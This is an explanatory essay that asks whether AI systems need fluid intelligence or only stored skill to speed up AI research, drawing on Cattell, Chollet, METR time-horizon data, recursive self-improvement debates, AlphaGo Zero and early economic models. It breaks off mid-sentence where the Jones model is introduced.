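# Whether automating AI research requires fluid intelligence or only crystallized research skill

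## Fluid intelligence, crystallized skill and the parts of AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of building better AI systems, from choosing research questions to training new models. AI systems already do part of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) reports that by early 2026 AI generated half of the new code at Google, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Yet by some measures these systems learn unfamiliar skills far less efficiently than people do.

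Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Some think that a system which mostly applies what it has already learned could greatly speed up AI research, perhaps enough that each advance would accelerate the next. Others think that research continually raises new problems, and that only a general learner like a human could solve them as they arise.

Unless AI R&D depends on the kind of learning that AI systems do poorly, their slow learning doesn't show that rapid progress is a long way off. If stored skill is enough, progress could be rapid even though the systems learn slowly. The pace matters because institutions already need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, as Chan and colleagues point out, and faster AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before the defences against them.

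### Two ways of dividing intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" in a 1943 paper on testing adult intelligence. He and John Horn later built them into a theory of how abilities develop over a lifetime. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reproduces the original definitions. Cattell defined fluid ability as a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old. He defined crystallized ability as habits of discrimination long established in a particular field. Fluid ability had originally formed those habits, but they no longer needed fresh insight to work.

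Knowing what a word means draws on crystallized ability, while working out how to use a ticket machine in a language one cannot read draws on fluid ability.

Brown argues from letters between Cattell and Donald Hebb, a psychologist who studied patients with brain injuries, that Cattell took the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence from Hebb and renamed it. Hebb held that a person may need intellectual power to find a better way of responding, but can often keep using it afterwards without that power. In research, finding the better way corresponds to making a discovery, and continuing to use it corresponds to applying that discovery in the hundredth experiment of the same type.

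The best evidence that fluid and crystallized abilities are distinct comes from ageing. On the Wechsler scales, a standard family of adult intelligence tests, the ability to solve new problems quickly peaks in the late twenties and falls by about five IQ points per decade from the mid-forties (Kaufman 2021, *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*). Facts and skills from schooling keep growing until about sixty, after adjusting for differences in education. A single ability could hardly rise and fall over the same years. Even for people, though, Kaufman warns that the two-way split is too simple. Later work by Horn and by John Carroll identified eight to ten broad abilities, among them processing speed and short-term memory, and some experts now count as many as twenty.

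François Chollet, an AI researcher, drew a related line for machines in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle tests that grew out of that paper, quotes the central definition, which equates a system's intelligence with its "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks. The measure makes allowance for priors, for experience and for what Chollet calls generalization difficulty. Priors are whatever the system has built in before it meets a task. Experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalization difficulty is the distance between the situations it has practised on and those it must handle. Leaving out its weights, Chollet's formula comes to roughly this:

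intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version expresses these quantities in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Suppose two programs start with the same priors and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after a thousand practice rounds and the other after ten million. The first is much more intelligent, even though they are equally skilled.

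Chollet's complaint about large models concerns the denominator in his definition of intelligence. A developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, in ARC Prize's word, and so hide how little the system generalizes by itself. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his comparison of skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. ARC Prize goes further and treats the ability to acquire skills as a prerequisite for any intelligence that could accelerate innovation. Chollet also doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible, so the definition comes from someone who takes a side in the dispute.

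The two distinctions match most closely in what Cattell called investment theory. According to the summary in *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)*, an article on a tablet-based test for children, fluid ability helps a person in childhood and adolescence acquire the skills and knowledge that go on to form crystallized ability. Chollet's measure is, in effect, the rate of that conversion.

Cattell's and Chollet's distinctions differ in other respects. Cattell counted both fluid and crystallized ability as intelligence, whereas Chollet treats skill as only a product of intelligence. Psychologists also compare people with other people, who share much the same innate priors and have had roughly comparable amounts of experience, so a test score can leave both out. Machines have no such common baseline, so Chollet's measure has to divide by priors and experience. A program can also solve a new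 problem without learning efficiently. It might solve an unfamiliar puzzle by searching through millions of candidate answers and gain no lasting skill. It would then have done what fluid intelligence is for, but it would still score badly on skill-acquisition efficiency.

For AI research, the most important difference between people and language models is where their stored skill comes from. A person's expertise is evidence of the fluid ability they used to acquire it, which is why we usually expect experts to adapt well. A language model gets much of its skill from training on more human writing than any person could read, so its expertise is weak evidence of how it would handle something new.

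### The six phases of AI research

Whether stored skill is enough depends on what tasks AI researchers do. Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand jobs into tasks, but its entries are too coarse here. One task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is an attempt at a finer breakdown. It groups more than sixty tasks into six phases, which the website Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The examples in the table follow tasks that Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues describe, and the last column gives only a first impression.

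| Phase | Example of a task | Looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing whether to scale up a new recipe for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text | Novel problem solving |
| Design | Working out which experiment would show whether a technique really improves a model | Novel problem solving, though often from a standard template |
| Build | Writing and debugging the code for the experiment | Stored skill |
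| Run | Watching a large training run and restoring it to health when something breaks | Stored skill |
| Analyze | Plotting results and looking for patterns across many runs | Stored skill, until a result is surprising |
| Communicate | Writing a memo on the main findings | Stored skill |

The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) divided the work in much this way. They rated engineering as easier to automate than generating ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles. They also said that hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes the time, although research needs both. The time a phase takes is therefore a poor guide to its importance, since an hour spent choosing the wrong question can waste a month of competent coding.

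There are several reasons to distrust the table, and they support different conclusions. One is that deciding which ideas to pursue may require less fluid intelligence than it seems to. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. If a model can do that after learning from the record of many earlier ideas, then part of research taste, or research judgement (the skill of choosing problems and dropping dead ends), may be crystallized. An experienced scientist's hunch could well be a habit of discrimination, in Cattell's sense, that no longer needs insight. However, choosing between two supplied ideas is a narrower task than coming up with a third.

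Much of the work of running experiments is routine, but some of it calls for fluid intelligence. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large training run can be tricky and requires rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Researchers may have to deal with a failure that nobody has seen before, in a run that is very expensive to restart.

It is also hard in principle to classify tasks as novel, because novelty depends on what the worker already knows. A model that has absorbed much of the published literature will find fewer things new than a doctoral student does. Much research combines known techniques in ways nobody has tried. People who see this recombination as applying stored skill will expect trained models to do much of the work, while those who think finding the right combination takes fluid intelligence will not. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement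 about whole phases of research.

In its list of AI research tasks, Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its pieces at very different times. It divided tasks that involve taste especially finely because people disagree about them. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole job with little or no human involvement. A 2 means that a person mostly directs the work, and a 4 means that the AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case the list would leave out the work that matters. For example, AI systems with other ways of passing on results may never need to write a memo.

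### How long a task AI systems can complete

The best-known yardstick of progress on such work is the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs an agent, which is a language model set up to work through many steps with tools such as a code editor, six times on each task. A logistic curve relates success to human time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* the model's horizon and *β* a number that sets how steeply success falls off, the curve is

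probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for newcomers to a project, who are closer to freelance contractors than to engineers who have spent two years with the code. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

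At the start of 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing figures from The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An increase from five hours to forty is three doublings in less than a year, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

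The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to about 92 hours. Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

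The time horizon is also a limited measure of research ability because its tasks have mostly had clear goals and automatic scoring, so it bears mainly on building and running experiments. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. The November update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the central question as how far progress on checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well when a computer can confirm the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where confirmation is slow or the goal is vague.

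This distinction between checkable and uncheckable work is separate from the one between stored skill and novel problem solving. A new mathematical theorem can be checked even though it is novel, while the judgement that a colleague's draft is good enough is routine but can't be checked. So when AI systems do worse at deciding than at building, the cause may be weak fluid intelligence, but it may also be a shortage of usable training signals, which could be easier to fix.

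### Recursive self-improvement and three separate claims

The larger worry, or hope, is that AI systems which do AI research will build better AI systems, which will do better research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people define the term differently. Two METR researchers surveyed its uses in a July 2026 note. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it whenever a model's capabilities feed back into improving models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Fluid Attacks, a security company, paraphrases Anthropic's version as the point at which an AI system could design and train its own successor, which then designs a better one. It adds that, according to Anthropic, AI has not reached that point and will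 not necessarily reach it.

Recursive self-improvement began some time ago under the loosest of these definitions, since engineers at AI companies use AI coding tools to build AI, but it has not begun under the strictest. A fully autonomous process could still be slow if each system improved its successor by less than the one before, and progress could accelerate sharply while people still made the main decisions. The METR researchers stopped using the term "recursive self-improvement" for technical purposes and instead ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

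Three claims should be kept separate, because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest is that AI speeds up AI research at all. A stronger claim is that AI gives research a large one-off gain, after which it continues at a much faster but steady pace. The strongest is that AI starts a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress feeds back into faster progress even if the number of human researchers and the stock of hardware stay fixed. When better software alone drives this acceleration, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

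Suppose that people working without AI need twelve months to make a certain amount of progress. A modest speed-up would cut that to ten months. A large one-off gain would cut it to three, and each later step of the same size would also take three. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the first step might take six months, the second three and the third six weeks. If the halving never stopped, infinitely many steps would fit into a single year, so something must eventually stop it, and the dispute is over how soon.

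In its first months, a self-sustaining acceleration could look just like a one-off gain, so even a large measured speed-up cannot settle which is under way. The METR note lists several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training or running models. Another is that the improved abilities might turn out to be specific to R&D. The researchers do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they do not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

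Crystallized skill could make the weakest claim true, since faster coding is enough for that. The strongest claim requires the acceleration to continue. Each round of research uses up some of the improvements that existing knowledge puts within reach, so the next generation of systems must find others fast enough to more than make up for the growing difficulty.

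## Arguments over whether skilled systems could drive recursive improvement

Long before any machine did AI research, people argued about whether machines could keep finding such improvements. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the classic version, which the mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The present argument is over whether a machine that lacks some of those abilities could set off anything similar.

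### Whether stored skill runs out

The simplest argument that stored skill cannot be enough goes like this:

1. Research is work on things that nobody yet knows.
2. Stored skill covers only things that somebody already knows.
3. Therefore a system with nothing but stored skill will sooner or later meet a research problem it cannot solve.

Few people defend this view in so bare a form, though François Chollet comes closest. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) hold that current systems can reliably automate a kind of work if the training text covers the relevant knowledge and the task gives a feedback signal that a machine can check. They say human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. They describe machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce new paradigms as science fiction.

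Yet they also accept that AI systems have begun to produce new scientific knowledge in fields with good coverage, and cite a result in quantum physics that Steve Hsu obtained by having one model propose and another verify. So the second premise can't be right as stated. "Not yet known" can describe a result or a method. An engineer who tries a familiar training trick on a new kind of network doesn't know what will happen, but knows how to find out. The argument works only for research that requires a method nobody has, and people disagree about how much AI research requires one.

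GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, is an awkward case for the argument that a system that does badly at unfamiliar games can only repeat what people already knew. It scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize in which players must work out the rules for themselves, but it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

A defender can fairly reply that mathematics meets both of Chollet's conditions, but this limits the argument to fields where machines cannot check the answers. A defender might also say that the game score was misleading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress the record of what it had done. But if a change of settings can triple the score, a low score is poor evidence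 that a system has only stored skill.

The argument also treats the store as fixed, although developers can retrain a model on whatever earlier models found.

### Chollet's argument from the history of science

Chollet made a different argument in an essay of November 2017, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Chollet still describes the idea of such an explosion on his website as a profound misunderstanding, both of intelligence and of how self-augmenting systems behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, quotes the essay and answers it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

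Part of the essay is about the nature of intelligence. Chollet holds that any intelligence is specialised for a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by tuning the brain alone. The part that bears more directly on AI research concerns science:

1. Science already improves itself, since each discovery gives later researchers better knowledge and tools.
2. Even so, it advances at a roughly linear pace, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel the feedback.
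3. AI that does AI research would be another system of this kind.
4. Therefore it would not explode either.

This argument doesn't depend on the difference between fluid and crystallized intelligence, and would also apply to a machine more inventive than any person. If the argument is right, how well AI systems learn makes no difference to whether an explosion happens. Stored skill might still be too little to produce one even if the argument is wrong.

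Chollet (2012) had already built a toy model of the same idea in *The Singularity is not coming*. In the model, a field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries possible with the same fixed amount of effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher made discoveries worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

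He then replaced the researchers with an AI that builds each discovery into its own code. Let the first discovery take time *T* and have value *K*. Each later discovery is less valuable by a factor *f*, and what the AI has learned so far speeds up its work. If *f* is 2, all the discoveries together can never be worth more than twice the first, so the speed-up levels off at some constant, *S*. After *N* discoveries,

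rate of progress ≈ *S* × *K* ÷ (*T* × *f*^*N*)

The top line stops growing while the bottom line keeps doubling. Ten discoveries later, progress is about a thousand times slower.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the returns fall. Chollet assumed an exponential decline, in which returns fall by the same factor at every step, but his own averages don't look exponential, since they drop by a factor of 2.6 from the first researcher to the second and only 1.3 from the second to the third. If returns fell slowly enough, accumulated knowledge would keep growing and could more than offset the decline. Chollet also allows that progress might be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries are available. This is a large concession, because even a temporary explosion could produce very large advances. He had no data at the time and told readers to treat the model as something from a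 random blog, though he later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as support.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human institutions and the need for every new person to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software could copy that knowledge. He points out that, over longer periods, the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages. He also suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, but it would hardly stay the same. The number is a guess, but the example shows that a bottleneck can absorb most of a gain and still leave a large one.

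Much of this reply is about machines with bigger and faster minds than ours, working as a single agent. Today's AI agents work inside companies, where people still decide who gets computing power, so they face some of the friction that Yudkowsky expects a machine to avoid.

The two men also measure progress differently. In an interview excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet says that the number of published papers measures the resources science consumes. That is reasonable, but his own claim of linear progress rests largely on impressions of how important discoveries were. AI research has a more definite measure, which is how much computing power a given level of performance requires. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that individual companies improve on this measure about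 fourfold each year, which is exponential growth. This doesn't refute Chollet, since the money and hardware going into AI have also soared, and other measures favour him. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a philosophical case against the singularity cites work by Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains.

The history of science may also be a poor guide because its workforce grew slowly. By Chollet's figures, the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years until 1900, then grew about tenfold over fifty years. A company that makes its models cheaper to run can have more automated researchers the same day. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Premise 2 is therefore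 an empirical question that an analogy with physics can't settle.

Chollet himself now works on machines that improve themselves. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview from March 2026, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn as broadly as people do, by about 2030. He also wants research to favour methods that can improve without human engineers as a bottleneck. This is consistent with the 2017 essay, since a machine could improve itself at a steady pace for decades, but it leaves him denying only that self-improvement would cause an intelligence explosion.

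### Whether incremental progress is enough

The best-known argument that stored skill could be enough comes from a company with an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets it out in reply to the objection that people still make the choices that matter most. In outline:

1. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. An example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
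2. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
3. Claude, Anthropic's model, is already very good at that kind of work.
4. Therefore AI can keep accelerating AI research even if it never acquires good research judgement.

Ball illustrates a similar view with a hypothetical company of 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within the current paradigm and 200 look for new paradigms. He concedes that models rarely come up with great insights but questions whether they need to. If small gains are plentiful, ten times as many researchers might find ten times as much each year. He thinks a tenfold increase is unlikely because the human staff were probably already finding most of the practical gains. Automation might instead double the yearly improvement or raise it by a fifth. In his most pessimistic case, it would only deliver the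 same gains sooner.

The argument is weakest where it moves from faster research to accelerating research. Anthropic speaks of "compounding acceleration", but its reasoning is that each person can now direct much more work, which raises the pace once. Better models can keep raising the pace while running experiments still takes most of the time. Once experiments take very little time, progress is limited by how fast people can choose directions and check results. Economic models of tasks that only humans can do formalize this limit. Anthropic concedes much of this. Human code review is already a bottleneck there, and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

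Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes the argument further in a comment on a later Anthropic chart of how much work its staff delegate to AI. He distinguishes between delegating tasks, automating a whole process, and making faster progress. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and release software moderately faster, but he sees no clear improvement for users. He also describes a paradox in science, where individual researchers produce more and more while collective progress slows by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse because researchers who consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas.

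His precedent is somewhat persuasive, although improvements in products are harder to measure than improvements in models. METR estimates, according to Salvaggio, that Anthropic recently made about two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, mostly through AI assistance. This is evidence that delegation makes a difference, but it is consistent with either a one-off gain or the start of a longer acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes roughly this middle position. He thinks self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he doesn't think it leads to a fast takeoff.

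Anthropic's first premise raises a problem for its argument. If a rare idea like the Transformer opens up years of incremental work, automating that work uses it up sooner. If a paradigm offered six years of incremental improvements and the next one arrived after six years, systems working ten times faster would finish in a little over seven months and then have little to do for more than five years. Chollet made a related point in 2012, when he advised researchers to look for new paradigms because effort has far more impact there. Anthropic's argument still holds if the current paradigm has much more to offer, or if fast execution also helps people find the next one. Anthropic also sees early signs that Claude's judgement is improving, in which case the problem might not last.

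### AlphaGo Zero and the knowledge production loop

A system with weak judgement might still add to its own skill by trying things, keeping what works and training on the results, so that it starts each round with more knowledge. Some writers call this a knowledge production loop. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

1. The program began with the rules of Go and an untrained neural network. For any position, the network produced a guess at the best moves and an estimate of who would win. At first both were worthless.
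2. Before each move the program searched through possible continuations, using the network's guesses to decide which ones to examine. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, partly because near the end of a game it could reach positions where the rules settle who has won.
3. The program played both sides until the game was over.
4. Training then adjusted the network, so that its first guess moved towards the move the search had preferred and its estimate moved towards the actual result.
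5. The next game began with a better network, so the same amount of searching found stronger moves.

In this debate's terms, the network's instant guess is crystallized skill and the search is a way of thinking. Each round of training turned some of the thinking into skill. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how, in three days, the program played itself millions of times, with no data from human games, and then beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players.

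AlphaGo Zero was not very intelligent by Chollet's measure, which is how efficiently a system learns new skills, since it needed millions of games to master Go and no person needs that many to become good at it. It still surpassed all human players because it could play games against itself very quickly. A system that learns little from each example can therefore improve fast if it gets examples quickly enough. Inefficient learning is a reason to expect slow AI progress only if experience in AI research is slow to gather.

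An experiment in AI research may tie up costly hardware for days, and people can disagree about what the result means, whereas a game of Go takes a computer very little time and always has a clear winner. Scientific American points out that current systems still rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as genuine progress. AlphaGo Zero could rely on the rules of Go for the last of these.

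Yudkowsky doubts that this marks a sharp boundary. He argues that human civilisation also taught itself, so he sees no strong reason why a more general machine could not teach itself to reason and do science as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. However, civilisation took thousands of years and relied on feedback from the physical world to correct its mistakes, so the example shows that such a loop is possible, but not that it is quick.

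Language models can already run a version of the recursive improvement loop on problems whose solutions a computer can check. In a system called SOAR, a model writes programs to solve visual puzzles, searches for better ones and then trains on the record of its searches. ARC Prize (2025) reports that this raised open-source performance on the first ARC-AGI test to as high as 52%, without a collection of solved examples.

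Go also differs from recursive self-improvement because people wrote AlphaGo Zero's search procedure and training rule, and neither changed during training. The program became better at Go without becoming better at learning. AI research is unusual because a system that became more skilled at it might find a better training rule for its successor. A loop that would only produce a champion in Go might therefore produce accelerating progress in AI research, provided that the experiments take little enough time and compute.

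### Replacing insight with search

Insight is useful in research largely because it saves effort. An experienced researcher tries five ideas where a novice would try five hundred. If trials take little time and computing power, and a computer can recognise success, a system without that insight could try all five hundred. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, goes as far as to say in ARC Prize's review of 2025 that "refinement is intelligence". By refinement he means a loop that generates many candidate solutions, tests them and uses the results to produce better ones.

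A little arithmetic shows when this is affordable. If each independent trial costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then

expected cost of a success = *c* ÷ *p*

Suppose that one idea in 10,000 works. If each trial costs a dollar, as when an agent runs a short piece of code, finding a working idea by blind search costs about $10,000. If each trial is a training run that costs a million dollars, the search costs about $10 billion. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten would cut either bill by a factor of 1,000. Insight therefore saves little money unless experiments are expensive.

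Chollet and colleagues describe a scaffold from the company Poetiq that wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, the scaffold raised accuracy from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Much the same happens inside models that reason at length. On one puzzle from the earlier ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning, while Deep Think, a related model that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

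Those ratios would make a search impractical if it relied on full-scale training runs, but they may be acceptable for speeding up a piece of code, where a trial takes seconds. Prices also fall, so a search that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year, although agents' searches tend to yield smaller gains as they go on.

Search also requires good automatic checkers, which Chollet and colleagues note take specialised work to build. The refinement scaffolds they have seen each suit a single domain. A checker also has to be extremely reliable when success is rare. If it wrongly passes one bad idea in a thousand, and only one idea in 10,000 is good, the search will turn up about ten false discoveries for every real one. Telling them apart is part of research judgement, so search can increase the need for that judgement even though it reduces the need for insight about what to try.

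Chollet accepts that search has succeeded, but according to Summify, he attributes the rise of coding agents to checkable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, and not necessarily to greater fluid intelligence. This is a criticism if the goal is to understand intelligence, but it counts in favour of stored skill as a way to speed up AI research, because the agents became useful without having to become more fluid.

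### The indirect route through a better learner

Suppose that Chollet is right and current methods can never produce an efficient learner. Skilled systems could still help people to discover a method that can:

1. More efficient ways of learning are possible, since human brains already use one.
2. Looking for them involves a great deal of coding, testing and analysis.
3. Skilled AI systems can do much of that work, while people supply the ideas.
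4. Therefore systems that learn inefficiently could hasten the arrival of one that learns efficiently.

This would help Ball's 200 researchers who work on new paradigms. He imagines a brilliant researcher with a large team of automated juniors, who can test many variations on an idea without first spending months persuading colleagues and managers to support it. He says the benefit depends on how good the ideas are, how many new directions remain, and how many of these can be explored without collecting new data from the real world. A household robot, for example, might need human perception data that an automated researcher cannot download. People inside each company would also still compete for computing power.

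Chollet's own work suggests what such a discovery might look like. Neural networks are usually trained by gradually adjusting millions or billions of numbers. His laboratory, Ndea, wants to search instead for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. According to Summify, he gives this approach about a 10 to 15% chance of success. He also suspects that the core of an AGI could fit in fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. If so, writing the code would not be the bottleneck. Skilled agents would be useful for testing thousands of candidate programs, but would contribute less if the difficulty lies in having the right idea.

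The history of self-improving algorithms gives some reason for caution. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, published algorithms meant to learn better ways of learning in 1987, when computing power was about a hundred million times more expensive. Yet Schmidhuber (2026) acknowledges in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that the most widely used learning algorithms are still fixed ones that people invented. He thinks cheap computing has now made self-improving software practical. He may be right, but nearly four decades of attempts suggest that finding better learning algorithms takes more than the idea of searching for them.

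A new method might also work very well on a small model and fail on a large one. Agents could rule out many bad methods with small tests, but somebody would still have to choose which of the rest justify the compute needed for a large test.

This argument leaves open whether the final acceleration needs fluid intelligence. Even if it does, stored skill might determine how soon the acceleration comes. That weakens the common inference that whatever language models cannot do must be far away. Chollet says they cannot do efficient general learning, yet he expects AGI in about 2030. Anthropic's scenario in which progress stalls also leaves room for the indirect route, since the company says that overcoming a shortage of judgement might require a new design to replace the Transformer.

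### Whether fluid ability is separate from stored skill

All these arguments become harder to state if fluid ability is a matter of degree, as Chollet treats it. In a comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet says that failing ARC-AGI-1 shows an almost total inability to adapt, whereas passing it shows "non-zero" fluid intelligence. On this view, today's systems have more than stored skill.

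Recent scores suggest that the degree has been rising quickly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the games without instructions, in a run that cost $26,000. It scored 99% with a different scaffold, supplied by OpenAI. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's statement that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with a special setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% for the 2025 winner.

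Some of that rise may itself reflect crystallized skill. ARC Prize suspected as early as 2025 that models had absorbed a lot of material about its first two tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, correctly used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it what the numbers stood for. As examples of a test enter the training data, the test gradually stops measuring how models handle novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, but results on it depend heavily on the scaffold, which mainly changes what the model can remember of its own attempts. An apparent lack of fluid intelligence may therefore be partly a lack of memory, since a person who forgot every previous move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game.

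Fluid ability may also consist partly of stored skill. The Decoder describes a design proposed by Chollet in which a system solves new problems using a library of reusable abstractions it has already stored. The system uses pattern recognition to pick out the ones that might be relevant, then searches for a way to combine them into a program for the problem. It adds anything useful it discovers to the library, which grows over time.

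Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a small system built on related principles without a neural network. It evolves short programs, and pattern-matchers supplied by its designers guide the search. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The score is modest, but it shows that simple parts can produce a little adaptability at almost no cost if the search is well guided.

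If new solutions mostly come from combining old parts, a larger library makes a system more adaptable. The extensive training of language models would then be an advantage for research as well as a substitute for learning. That training matters less if progress depends on parts that can't be made by combining existing ones. Chollet's library is supposed to gain new abstractions as the system solves problems, but it isn't clear how far this can go without people.

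The argument that stored skill runs out would then have to conclude that a system could go beyond what people already know, but that each step would take more resources the further it lay from what the system had learned. Steps without a reliable check would take the most. Marcus expects even GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers are checkable and to have many problems with open-ended work. In AI research, speeding up a training program would therefore take relatively few resources, while choosing which line of research deserves the next large training run would take many more.

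## Economic models of research in which some tasks stay human

If AI systems become very good at some parts of research but stay poor at others, the overall effect depends on how much extra work on one part can make up for too little work on another. Economists can calculate this effect, given some assumptions. Most of their models of AI research build on one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in ordinary economies.

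### The Jones model and the returns to research effort

In Jones's model, progress depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *A* the level of technology. For AI, *A* usually means the efficiency of the software, or how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power. Then

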